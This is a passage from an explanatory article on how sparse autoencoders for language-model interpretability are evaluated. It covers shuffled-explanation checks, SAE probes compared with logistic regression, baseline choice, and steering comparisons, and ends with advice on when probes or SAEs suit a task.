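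Shuffling the explanations is a more direct check. Chen had a commercial model predict how strongly 49 features would respond to each word in new passages. The correlation between its predictions and the real activations averaged 0.33 with the correct explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence for an explanation only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. Chen cautions that the shortcuts don't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

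### How the choice of baseline affects the result

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* proposes checking whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve on existing methods in practical tasks. It tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and incorrect labels. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Google DeepMind's team had expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false.

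Other researchers found that SAE features made better classifiers than the model's own activations. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this comparison used only the activations at the last word. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* added a stronger baseline that combines activations from the whole text, which reduced the apparent advantage of SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that this explains the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways.

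They found a similar problem with comparisons of steering, which means changing activations to control a model's output. When the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one based on SAE features scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, so the SAE features may not be the reason for the gap.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when predicting a known property, and including directions calculated directly from the activations when steering. They see a stronger case for SAEs in exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for. Losing to a probe is weak evidence against SAEs in that setting, because someone has to choose a concept and label examples of it before training the probe.
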